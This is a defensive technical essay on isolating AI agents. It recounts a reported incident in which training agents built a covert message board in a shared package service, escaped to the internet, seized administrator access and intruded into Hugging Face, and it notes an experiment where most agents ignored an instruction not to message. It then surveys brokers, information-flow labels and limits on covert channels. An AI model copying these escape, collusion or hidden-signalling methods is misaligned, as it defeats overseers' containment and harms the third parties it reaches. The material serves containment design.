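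| Mirror that updates on a schedule | At times the operator sets | Nothing in the stored packages |
| Fixed snapshot | Never while agents work | Nothing in the stored packages |

Agents can still change the contents of a package cache that fetches on demand after uploads are turned off, because the cache stores each new package they request. One agent's read therefore changes what another agent can find. This is a modern form of Lampson's storage channel. A scheduled mirror or a snapshot avoids it for the packages themselves, but the operator should also hide download counts, logs and lists of recent requests.

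Shared storage has the same weakness. A *build cache*, for example, keeps compiled code for later runs to reuse, so one agent's output becomes another agent's input by design. The usual remedy is to let only a trusted job write to the shared area and give each run a private scratch area that the operator deletes afterwards.

### A note about a missing file

OpenAI trained and tested its models in a research environment that gave each run its own container. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the containers were supposed to install packages from internal mirrors instead of contacting public registries directly. This reduced outside access and made installation more reliable. The main mirror, the internet-connected package service mentioned earlier, was Artifactory, a repository manager from JFrog. Some runs could also use a web cache, which fetched internet content under central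 controls.

Many runs used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI's list of events calls it a reader credential, but agents could also write files with it.

The first known file that an agent wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents that the agent could not open without internet access. The agent tried for a long time, and at one point it attempted to reach the internet through Artifactory, which failed but left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent lacked a protein database that its task required. It reasoned that an agent in a different container might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. From 13 May, other agents exploring the service found such notes and began to leave their own, and the collection became a message board.

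OpenAI states that the agents built the board with the credential they had been given, "without exploiting a vulnerability". The board required only that agents could write to the service, that other agents could list and read what they wrote, and that files outlived the runs that created them. A fully patched Artifactory with the same settings would have allowed the same board.

Because the files lasted, agents that never ran at the same time could still communicate. Drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June and that it could benefit from earlier models' messages. Deleting each container at the end of its run, a standard precaution, does not prevent this. A shared store gives a memory to every program that can reach it, which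 Lampson's rules did not allow for.

### Internet access, an alert and a rebuild

On 26 May agents first used a flaw in Artifactory to send requests to outside addresses of their choice, relying partly on information from the board. The containers still had no direct internet connection. Security engineers call a program in Artifactory's position a *confused deputy* because it uses its greater access on behalf of its callers without checking whether they are entitled to the result.

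The web cache failed in a different way on the same day. Agents in an unrelated workload had access to the cache and found credentials that strangers had accidentally published online. The cache forwarded write requests as well as read requests, so the agents could use those credentials to set up a small relay on an outside hosting site. A cache that only served stored pages would not have forwarded the write requests.

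An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access at about this time, but its warning had little effect. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the later incident did not know the board existed or understand what contact between agents meant.

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used the shared credential to gain administrator access, and then installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the service itself. The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop. They may have done so because scanning is normal in a test of hacking skill, but the responders already had evidence that supposedly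 separate agents were communicating through a service with internet access.

The activity went on for another week, until it overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and a rebuilt version was running early on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the parts of the service with known flaws and restricted the requests that agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

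These repairs dealt with the flaws OpenAI knew about but did not change the design. Agents on unrelated tasks still shared one complicated service that could reach the internet. The first three recorded attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed, but an agent succeeded just after midnight on 8 July (UTC). Sixteen hours later, the board was back too. The rebuilt service still accepted certain changes from clients that had not logged in, so removing the credential had not stopped agents from writing to it.

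### Twelve hundred agents

The evaluation running at the time was ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. In its first public account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" because it could use the network only to install packages through the internal service.

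Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened on the new board. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Some that were looking for a way to cheat saw from the cache that other clients were fetching packages, and so learned that they were not alone. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts are estimates. The investigators relied on data from OpenAI and used AI agents for much of the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable.

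A working filter can achieve little if a shared service offers a way around it. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container tried to open an internet connection from that machine. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

From 11 to 13 July, agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of material about their evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin halting the evaluations that day, and on 20 July OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. Responders disabled 311 repositories inside Artifactory that agents had used for the board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

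The 311 repositories would have made the board difficult to close by hand. By OpenAI's estimate, one storage area held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory in July, but deleting it would still have left hundreds of other places where the agents could start again. Old material was also dangerous. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache that anyone could read, and used it to regain administrator access without breaking in again.

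A board also lets every agent use a way out that only one of them has found. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out. If the agents are isolated from each other, 1.2 of them will find one on average. If they all read a shared board, there is a chance of $1 - 0.999^{1200}$, or about 70%, that at least one agent finds a route and all 1,200 can then use it, so the average number of agents with a route rises to about 840. The real difference is smaller, because not all agents read the board or trust what they find there. Still, Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached results that single agents of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents even ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the result would help others.

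### What the unsolved tasks explain

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks are 22% of the evaluation, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from among them. If the 93% counts each task once, a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

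Agents seem to have turned to the board because they were stuck. The events of May fit that explanation, since they began with a missing file and some unreachable documents. However, the tasks that were never solved are not quite the same as the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators consider 30 to 40% of the targets impossible to attack through the intended weakness, which would be at least 269 tasks. One possible reason this differs from the number never solved is that OpenAI's grader did not check which weakness an agent had used, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by exploiting a different weakness.

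OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to do more reasoning, and an agent with an unsolvable task is likely to use all the time it has. Many agents also kept going after they had the right answer, because they mistakenly believed that the grader would reject an answer obtained by cheating.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in separate containers on an offline network. Half of them could not finish because the decryption key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. The configuration listed a shared board, and no rule mentioned messaging. Of the 35 stuck agents, 11 posted requests for their key, the first within about a minute of the start, and all 35 read other agents' posts. None of the agents holding keys opened the board,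 so none of the stuck agents received its key. In a control run, the same line of the configuration listed a read-only mirror instead, and none of the 70 agents posted.

That zero doesn't show that a read-only mirror can withstand an agent that tries to write to it. The board was still running in the control, so the experiment tested only whether agents look for a channel that nobody has mentioned to them. OpenAI's agents did find an unadvertised channel, but they had stronger models, much larger budgets and weeks to find it.

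When the researchers added an instruction not to message other workers, 39 of 50 stuck agents (78%) posted anyway. The researchers also told agents in those runs how they would be scored, so the increase from the earlier 31% doesn't show that the rule made things worse. But most stuck agents ignored the instruction, so it can't serve as a boundary. Wang and colleagues advise builders to keep shared services out of the sandbox altogether.

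OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that letting every isolated agent reach one component with network access was simply bad design, of a kind his field has dealt with for thirty years. Horatau has the better case about the board, because its appearance is hard to call rare. Agents built one in May without exploiting anything, were coordinating on a second Artifactory installation by 17 June, and built another board within days of the July rebuild.

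The models' behaviour still mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. With a hundredfold drop, the chance that at least one agent finds a route falls from 70% to about 1% in the arithmetic above. But even with that drop, the chance rises to 26% if 30,000 agents share the board.

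A leaky boundary in training can also make the next model harder to contain. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment and using improvised channels. It also found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool and believes this habit carried over to improvised channels.

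### Matching remedies to failures

OpenAI adopted some of the remedies below. Others are general practice, and would have addressed the same failures.

| What failed | Remedy | Whose remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could write where other agents read | Read-only mirror | General practice |
| Many runs used one credential | Separate credential for each run | General practice; OpenAI withdrew the shared one |
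| Agents' requests made the service connect outward | Package snapshot prepared in advance | General practice |
| A complex service had one flaw after another | Removal of the service | OpenAI |
| The sandbox's filter did not cover the service's own exit | Two independent network layers | OpenAI |

A *read-only mirror* removes the board if it refuses every kind of change from every client. OpenAI's July repairs show how easy it is to miss one kind. It is safer to start from a service that permits nothing and then allow downloads than to start from a full repository manager and block the dangerous functions one at a time. Operators should also test the mirror by trying to write to it from a sandbox, with and without a credential. A mirror that agents can't write to may still fetch from the internet on demand, so making it read-only does not by itself close that path.

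*Separate credentials* let operators limit each run to its own area and cut off one run without stopping the rest. They also make it possible to tell from the logs which agent wrote a file. Each credential should expire when its run ends. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens from the rebuilt service that were valid for a year, far longer than any evaluation lasts. Separate credentials do not help if they all permit writing to an area that everyone can read, and they would not have prevented the flaw that turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's.

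A *prepared snapshot* removes the outward connection, which neither of those measures does. An operator would typically build one in the following way:

1. List the packages that the tasks need, along with everything those packages depend on.
2. Download them with a job that no agent can reach or influence.
3. Record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
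4. Copy the files to a simple server that has no outside connection and accepts no uploads.
5. Have the sandbox compare each file with its recorded hash before installing it.

The hashes guard against tampering inside the boundary. In July an agent got Artifactory to store content it chose under the name of a trusted container image, the file from which a new container starts. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the altered image. If a run had requested it, a hash recorded beforehand would have exposed the swap. The list of hashes has to be stored where agents cannot edit it, or they could replace both a file and its hash.

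On 20 July, OpenAI blocked access to Artifactory from the research containers, and it later removed the service from that environment completely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, extended this to other potentially vulnerable shared services. The step was drastic, but the evidence supported it. Between late May and mid-July, agents had found flaws in how Artifactory fetched outside content, renewed credentials, stored container images and processed one package format, and patching those flaws could not show that its other functions were sound.

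Agents still need packages, so the removed service needs a replacement. OpenAI's August plan lets high-risk workloads use a cached internet service where a specific workflow requires it, but forbids them any direct or transitive internet access. These two rules are compatible if the cache only serves copies that an operator stored earlier. A cache that fetches pages when agents request them and keeps the results where other runs can see them has the same two weaknesses as Artifactory. OpenAI permits live fetching only for workloads that aren't high-risk, case by case.

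On 9 July, the outbound filter held, but the package service provided another way out. In response, OpenAI now restricts high-risk workloads with two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the surrounding cluster, a group of connected computers. According to the August post, the aim is that taking over one workload or one supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. This goal is stricter than configuring a filter correctly, because designers have to assume that agents have taken over the package service and then check whether a path to the outside still exists.

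The two layers also have to fail independently. If they do, and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. But if one stolen administrator credential can disable both, the second layer adds almost no protection. OpenAI faced this danger on 19 July, when agents got into a cloud store and read 956 secrets, including keys for Artifactory and credentials for the security monitoring tool. The agents also used stolen credentials to create new connection points between OpenAI's cloud and the public internet. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

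These remedies did not end the problem. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported in September that another model had reached the internet during training, this time through a gap in how name lookups were handled, and that OpenAI had paused training again. A name resolver is also a shared service, though administrators may overlook this because it stores no files.

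In October OpenAI went further and stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement as "an offline world" with several layers of isolation. The company's red team, which attacks its own systems to test them, also examined whether agents on isolated tasks could still communicate.

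### The cost to research

OpenAI said on 21 July that its emergency controls came "at the cost of research velocity". By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was on hold, and a significant number of workloads had yet to move to the new environment. It prioritised safety and alignment work in that move. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

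OpenAI has not published a total cost, and isolation did not cause all of the delays. The company was also responding to signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it used part of the pause to extend monitoring. Much of the expense came from rebuilding a large research environment while people were trying to use it. A team that starts with a snapshot and separate credentials would avoid most of that expense. It would mainly have to maintain the snapshot by deciding which packages to include, replacing old versions and handling requests for missing ones.

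Upkeep matters for security as well as convenience, because a snapshot that lacks a necessary package makes a solvable task impossible, and impossible tasks sent agents looking for other routes. OpenAI admits that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A designer who tightens the boundary should therefore check that each task can be completed with what is inside before any agent starts. Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI now rewards its models in training for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely.

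Some packages will still be missing, so it is sensible to keep a list of those that agents request and might be added to the next snapshot. A person should review the list, or a fixed policy should limit it to known packages. If a program automatically downloads everything on it, agents can again cause outside requests, though with a delay.

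## Passing messages between agents through a broker

Agents that work as a team need an official way to communicate, or they may improvise one, as OpenAI's agents did with a package service. A broker can provide an official channel. The agents' sandboxes connect to the broker and not to each other, and the broker has no route to the outside.

### One message, step by step

Suppose the coder agent has fixed the faulty program and sends the tester a request to run it. In a well-built broker, this message goes through six steps.

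1. *Sender identity.* The broker identifies the coder by the credential on its connection and ignores any name inside the message. Otherwise a misled coder could write to the tester in the planner's name.
2. *Permission.* The broker looks up coder → tester in a table of permitted pairs and refuses the message if the pair is missing. Each direction needs its own entry.
3. *Format.* The broker compares the message with a *schema*, a description of the fields a message may have and the values each may take. It rejects unknown fields and builds a new message from the values it has checked. Forwarding the original text would risk the same trouble as in host-name filters, where two programs read one text differently.
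4. *Size and rate.* The broker measures the message and counts how many the coder has sent recently, then delays or refuses anything over the limit. Each pair should have its own queue, because an agent that fills a shared queue changes what other agents can do, and they can notice.
5. *Delivery.* The message goes into a queue that only the tester can read, and the broker deletes it from there after the tester collects it.
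6. *Record.* The broker logs the message and its decision, including refusals.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents, *AgenticOS*, in which such a record holds the caller, the permission it used, short fingerprints of the input and output, the policy version and the result. Fingerprints save space and expose later tampering, but an investigator who wants to know what two agents told each other also needs the full text, stored where no agent can read it.

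The checks also have to block messages when they crash. Metere (2026) points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that software that runs agents often ignores a crash in an add-on so that messages keep flowing. A check that blocks messages by raising an error would then let them through. In Metere's design, a check must return an explicit refusal to block a message, and the surrounding software also treats a crash in an active check as a refusal.

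A shared folder offers few of these controls. The operating system can restrict who opens a file, but it does not check what the file contains. Some tools, such as *ActPlane* (2026), track data through files. *ActPlane* attaches a label to a file or process and copies the label whenever another process reads the data, starts from a labelled process or opens a connection. This helps an operator trace where information may have gone and stop it at a later step, but agents can still write free-form content to the folder.

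A direct socket carries any stream of bytes, so two agents connected by one can run any protocol over it, and one agent can relay traffic for the other. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace all sockets and pipes between agents with structured messages. This makes ordinary development tools harder to use, because they are built to use files and sockets and need an adapter to work through a broker.

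A broker is a shared service, so it can go wrong in the ways that OpenAI's package service did. It should do very little. Agents don't need to browse old messages, list other agents' queues or install plug-ins.

### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built and measured a brokered system for assistants that run other companies' apps. In an ordinary assistant, all the apps share one language model and one memory, so a malicious ride-booking app can instruct the model to add $10 to a rival's fare, as happened in one test. IsolateGPT runs each app in a *spoke*, a separate process with its own model and memory. A central *hub* takes the user's request, chooses an app and sends that app the data it needs.

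Spokes can work together only through the hub. When an email app needs a file from a cloud drive, its spoke requests that function from the hub without naming an app. The hub sends back the required formats for the request and the answer, and temporary identifiers. It issues these identifiers itself so that an app cannot invent a partner. The email app's model helps fill in the request, and the hub relays it if the user agrees. The answer comes back the same way.

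The components that send and receive these messages contain no language model, so instructions planted in a message cannot change how they behave. They drop malformed requests before the user sees them. Simple values such as dates and whole numbers may not need a human check, but free text does, because no program reliably recognises a malicious instruction. To help the user decide, the hub compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran, and shows a warning if the request was not in the plan.

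Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to take over other apps or steal data. Against a comparison system without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as asking the user for permission, and a warning appeared every time. Protection in those cases depends on how the user responds, which the evaluation did not measure with real users. In an unattended team of agents, a policy written in advance would have to make that decision.

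IsolateGPT got the same share of app tasks right as the comparison system, including 95% of those that required apps to collaborate. It added less than 30% to the response time for 75.73% of the 103 test queries, but 42 of those queries used no app. For queries in which apps collaborated, which matter most here, the average time rose from about 25 seconds to 49. In a sample of queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much.

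Checking messages caused little of that delay. In the collaboration tests, about 97% of the extra time was spent planning and retrieving stored data, mostly because each spoke has to plan with its own model. A team of agents that run separate models already does this planning, so adding a broker should slow it down much less. The tests also used GPT-4, which was slow and expensive by present standards.

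### Letting an owner set each agent's connections

IsolateGPT asks for permission as requests arise. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes that the owner instead choose a communication state for each agent. An agent can be connected, send-only, receive-only, limited to the same owner's agents, limited to an allowlist, limited to its upstream software source, or fully isolated. Both the broker and the network rules enforce the choice. An isolated agent can still work locally and talk to its owner but cannot contact other agents or outside repositories.

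For the repair team, an owner might make a log-reading agent send-only, so that nobody can send it instructions, and give the coder an allowlist containing the planner and tester. If the coder starts behaving oddly, the owner can isolate it without stopping the others.

Yang also limits what agents gain by creating other agents. A new agent that combines two existing ones starts with, at most, the permissions that both of them hold and the owner approves:

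$$P_{\text{new}} \subseteq P_A \cap P_B \cap P_{\text{owner-approved}}$$

If the new agent received every permission either parent held, a parent that can read secrets and a parent that can publish could produce an agent that can do both. Agents in the design also cannot read each other's complete memory, pass on credentials or change one another's permissions. Yang proposes the design without an implementation or test results.

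### Permitted pairs that add up to a forbidden path

A table of permitted pairs can allow what the designer meant to forbid, even if every entry is correct. Suppose an operator gives the tester an outside connection so that it can publish test results. The table permits planner → tester and tester → outside, but has no entry for planner → outside. If the planner sends the tester a confidential document and the tester includes it in its published report, the document leaves the boundary in two permitted steps. This could happen without any hostile intent if the tester summarises everything it received.

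A few permitted links can create many indirect paths like this one. In a ring of ten agents where each may message only the next, the operator has permitted 10 of the 90 possible one-way pairs. Information can still travel from any agent to any other, and if one agent has an outside connection, all ten have a path to it.

The simplest remedy is to remove the tester's outside connection. If the work requires that connection, the operator can split the tester in two, so that the part that publishes receives only a pass or a fail. Some newer designs track interactions between agents and tools. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes one called SEAgent, which records these interactions in a graph and treats an agent that borrows another's permissions as a form of the confused-deputy problem. Rashidi also found that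 researchers almost never test isolation designs and access-control designs on the same benchmark, so it is hard to say which stops more attacks.

### Labels that travel with the data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate because it only allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. Information-flow control attaches a label that travels with the data, so a later check can depend on where the data came from as well as on who is sending it.

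A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If agents A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both:

$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

An integrity label records whether data came from a trusted source, and a result is untrusted if any of the data used to produce it was untrusted. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used, so the cautious rule is to label its output untrusted if the model read anything untrusted.

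In the example, the planner's confidential document carries the label {planner, coder, tester}. Once the tester has read it, everything the tester writes carries a label at least as strict. If the tester then tries to publish, the check blocks the attempt because outsiders are not on the list. Before reading the document, the tester can publish results made from public material, which a blanket ban on its outside connection would have prevented.

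*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, an agent that Costa, Köpf and colleagues built on this principle at Microsoft. The main difficulty is that one untrusted email would cause the agent's whole conversation to be labelled untrusted, blocking most of its later actions. FIDES therefore stores such data in a *variable*, a named container that the planning model can pass on without reading the contents. If the planner needs information about the contents, it can query a second model, which has no tools. The system can restrict that model's answer to yes or no, or to one option from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which leaves very little room for a planted instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it.

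CaMeL, another 2025 design, also hides untrusted data in variables. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how it differs from FIDES. CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES may open a variable and read all of it, but the variable's label then restricts what FIDES can do. CaMeL is stricter and suits tasks whose steps are known in advance.

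Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the standard prompt injection test. They compared it with a basic agent, with and without label checks. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks each completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
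| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The checks stopped every attack that broke the policy, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent, which lacked them. But FIDES's task completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than the basic agent's. Some of this loss is hard to avoid. For example, many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the checks cannot distinguish those instructions from planted ones.

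Stronger models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Kolluri and colleagues also made the planner aware of the labels and rules, so it could avoid opening a variable too early. With no human approvals allowed, their version completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to labels. An agent without labels completes more tasks only if it may act without limits, while real products ask a person to approve risky actions. With labels, the agent needs to ask only when the rules can't determine whether an action is allowed, and one answer can cover many actions. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten steps. This is a fair point for an assistant with a user nearby, but it doesn't help a team of agents running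 unattended.

FIDES's guarantee covers data that an agent copies into an action, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If a secret determines whether the tester publishes a harmless report, that choice leaks one bit of the secret, even though every word in the report is public. Costa and colleagues considered a rule that would also stop this leak, but rejected it because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after an agent had read something secret.

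### Labels in a whole team

Labels cause more lost work when agents pass them to each other. Agents remember what they read, so one sensitive file can gradually mark everyone's work as sensitive, a problem known as *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They spread tasks of up to 20 tool calls across teams with different layouts and counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The count is a proxy for lost work because a cautious policy might block any of those calls.

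With five agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, a star layout with a coordinating agent in the middle lost about 5 percentage points more than the best possible layout, a tree about 4 more, and a ring about 3 more. A full mesh, in which every agent can message every other, lost nothing extra. But it needs 10 two-way links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and each link needs monitoring.

The star in the simulation did badly because the agent at its centre remembered the sensitive material it forwarded and spread the label to later messages. A broker also sits at the centre of a star, but one with no language model can keep a separate label for each message. It should then lose no more than a mesh does, while leaving only one place to monitor.

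Gregory and colleagues also found that concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents often helped. No layout eliminated the loss, because some steps depend on sensitive data. At some point a person or a rule has to *declassify* a result, or judge it safe to treat as less sensitive. A broker is a convenient place to apply such a rule. For example, it could let through a pass-or-fail result from a group that handles secrets.

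### Instructions that spread through permitted messages

A message can carry a planted instruction through a broker and still pass every check, because the sender is genuine, the two agents are allowed to communicate and the text fits its field. The harmful task may also be split among several agents, with each step looking like ordinary work to the agent doing it. For example, one agent retrieves a confidential document, another rewrites it and a third emails it to an outsider.

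*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem and a defence against it on four existing sets of harmful tasks, covering prompt injection, tool misuse, risky code and harmful web browsing. In a team of agents with no added defence, an average of 69.3% of the attacks succeeded.

SafeFlow labels the user's original request with the risks it involves, such as reading sensitive data or sending something outside, and copies these labels to every delegated task and message. Reversible steps can run immediately, but SafeFlow holds back irreversible ones, such as sending an email or deleting data. It then puts the whole chain together and checks it for forbidden combinations. It releases a held action only if the task needs it and its target is authorised.

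SafeFlow reduced average attack success to 12.7%, compared with 27.5% for GuardAgent, 30.0% for AegisLLM and 45.7% for AutoDefense. Those three defences examine the prompt or the next action, while SafeFlow also examines the messages between agents, which probably explains much of its advantage. SafeFlow also reduced completion of harmless tasks from about 95% to 91%.

A defence can score well against attacks by refusing nearly everything, so Dai and colleagues also paired each harmful task with a harmless one. A pair counted as a success only if the agents finished the harmless task and the defence blocked the harmful one. SafeFlow succeeded on 75% to 82% of pairs, depending on the set of tasks, and no rival exceeded 68%.

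SafeFlow's labels offer weaker protection than those in FIDES because they depend partly on a language model's judgment of what a request means, which can be wrong. FIDES labels record where the data came from, which the tools can supply. When the researchers disguised harmful requests using known techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, SafeFlow's attack success rate rose to between 19% and 32%. The workflows were also small, with 3 to 10 steps and messages. On average, SafeFlow added 8.8 seconds and almost four model calls to a harmful workflow.

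Everything such a defence must inspect already passes through the broker. The broker can record which earlier message led to each new one, keep the original request's labels attached and hold irreversible actions until the chain is complete. It should also mark every message with its original source, so that the tester receives text from a web page as web text and not as advice from the coder.

### How much a message can hide

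Labels and warnings deal mainly with agents that somebody has misled, but two agents that cooperate against the rules can hide information in messages that look harmless. Reid and colleagues include such hidden coordination among the failures that organisations should expect from multi-agent systems. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some agents can hide meaning in messages that an automated auditor has approved. Checking a message's wording therefore cannot guarantee that it has no hidden meaning.

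The designer can still limit how much there is room for. A field with eight options can carry at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A message with three such fields can carry at most 9 bits, while 2,000 free characters from an alphabet of 64 symbols can carry up to 12,000:

$$3 \times \log_2 8 = 9 \qquad\qquad 2{,}000 \times \log_2 64 = 12{,}000$$

These upper limits cover everything in the message, including its legitimate content. A 256-bit secret key would need at least 29 of the short messages but would fit in 43 characters of the long one. The rate limit matters as much as the format, because an agent that sends one 9-bit message a minute can send 12,960 bits in a day, slightly more than one long message can hold.

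An agent can also convey information by choosing whether and when to send. If it may send one fixed message each minute or stay silent, that choice can convey one bit a minute. If it has to send once a minute but can choose the second, and the receiver can see when the message arrives, the timing can convey up to $\log_2 60$, or about 5.9 bits. Metere accepts that an agent can always leak a bit by sending or not sending. The defender aims to make the rate too low to be useful and to measure what remains.

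### Reducing the room

*Fixed formats* reduce capacity the most. A status report can consist of three choices from lists, such as the module, the test result and the urgency, with no field for comments. But a coding team also has to exchange code, which can't be reduced to choices from a short list. It is more realistic to give the coder and tester access to the same secrets, let them exchange large files, and require the fixed format for messages between their group and other agents.

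*Padding* makes all messages the same length. If a message can have 0 to 2,000 characters, its length alone can carry almost 11 bits of information. Padding hides the original length from an observer who can see a message's size but not read it. It does little to stop a sender from using length to signal to the intended receiver, who can usually see where the real text ends.

*Batching* means that the broker collects messages and releases them at fixed times, in an order that it sets. A random delay is less demanding, but Metere notes that it only reduces the information that timing can carry, while a fixed schedule removes the sender's control over timing. The broker can also require exactly one message from each agent in every period. An agent then can't signal by staying silent, and "nothing to report" is one of the messages that the designer has already counted. Batching slows the team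 down. If messages arrive at random moments, a one-minute schedule delays each by half a minute on average, which adds 20 minutes to a task with 40 exchanges.

A *bit budget* limits the total amount of hidden information that can still get through. In Metere's system, each destination has an account that refills at a steady rate. The software estimates how much hidden information a message could hold and deducts that amount from the account. When the account is empty, the software delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The system also rewrites text and filters images and sound. Metere tested it against 15 working techniques for hiding data and reports that nothing got through on any channel the system could close. One image channel stayed open, with limited capacity, because closing it would have ruined the pictures.

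That result covers only the techniques tested, and the budget depends on estimates. A stricter broker would deduct the full capacity of every message. With a budget of 90 bits an hour, an agent could then send ten of the 9-bit messages, but one 2,000-character message would use up more than five days' allowance, so a guaranteed low limit is impractical for free text. Metere's estimates let ordinary prose through, at the risk of missing a technique that the scanner doesn't recognise.

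Budgets for separate destinations also add up. An agent allowed to send 90 bits an hour to each of 20 receivers can send 1,800 bits an hour in total, and the receivers may be able to combine what they get. The broker therefore also needs to cap the total for each sender and for each group of agents that might be working together.

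## One-way links

A broker can limit what agents send only while its software works as intended. On some connections, a designer can use a *data diode*, a network device that can physically carry data in only one direction. Military and intelligence agencies use diodes to connect classified networks to less sensitive ones, and nuclear power plants use them to protect critical systems. The send-only permission in Yang's design has a similar aim, but software enforces it.

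### What the hardware guarantees

An ordinary fibre-optic link has a light path in each direction, with a transmitter at one end and a sensor at the other. A data diode has a path in only one direction. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a diode for about $70 from two converters that join fibre to ordinary network cable. The sending converter wouldn't transmit data unless it received a signal, so they used a splitter to feed some of its own light back. They attached no fibre to the receiving converter's transmitter and covered it with electrical tape.

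A firewall rule can also permit traffic in only one direction, but the equipment behind the rule still works both ways. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the firewall can change the rule, and an administrator can change it by accident. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which covers industrial control systems, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries stress the risk of accidental changes. A configuration mistake cannot open a return path through a diode. Many "outbound only" firewall rules also let replies back in, because they only control which side may open a connection.

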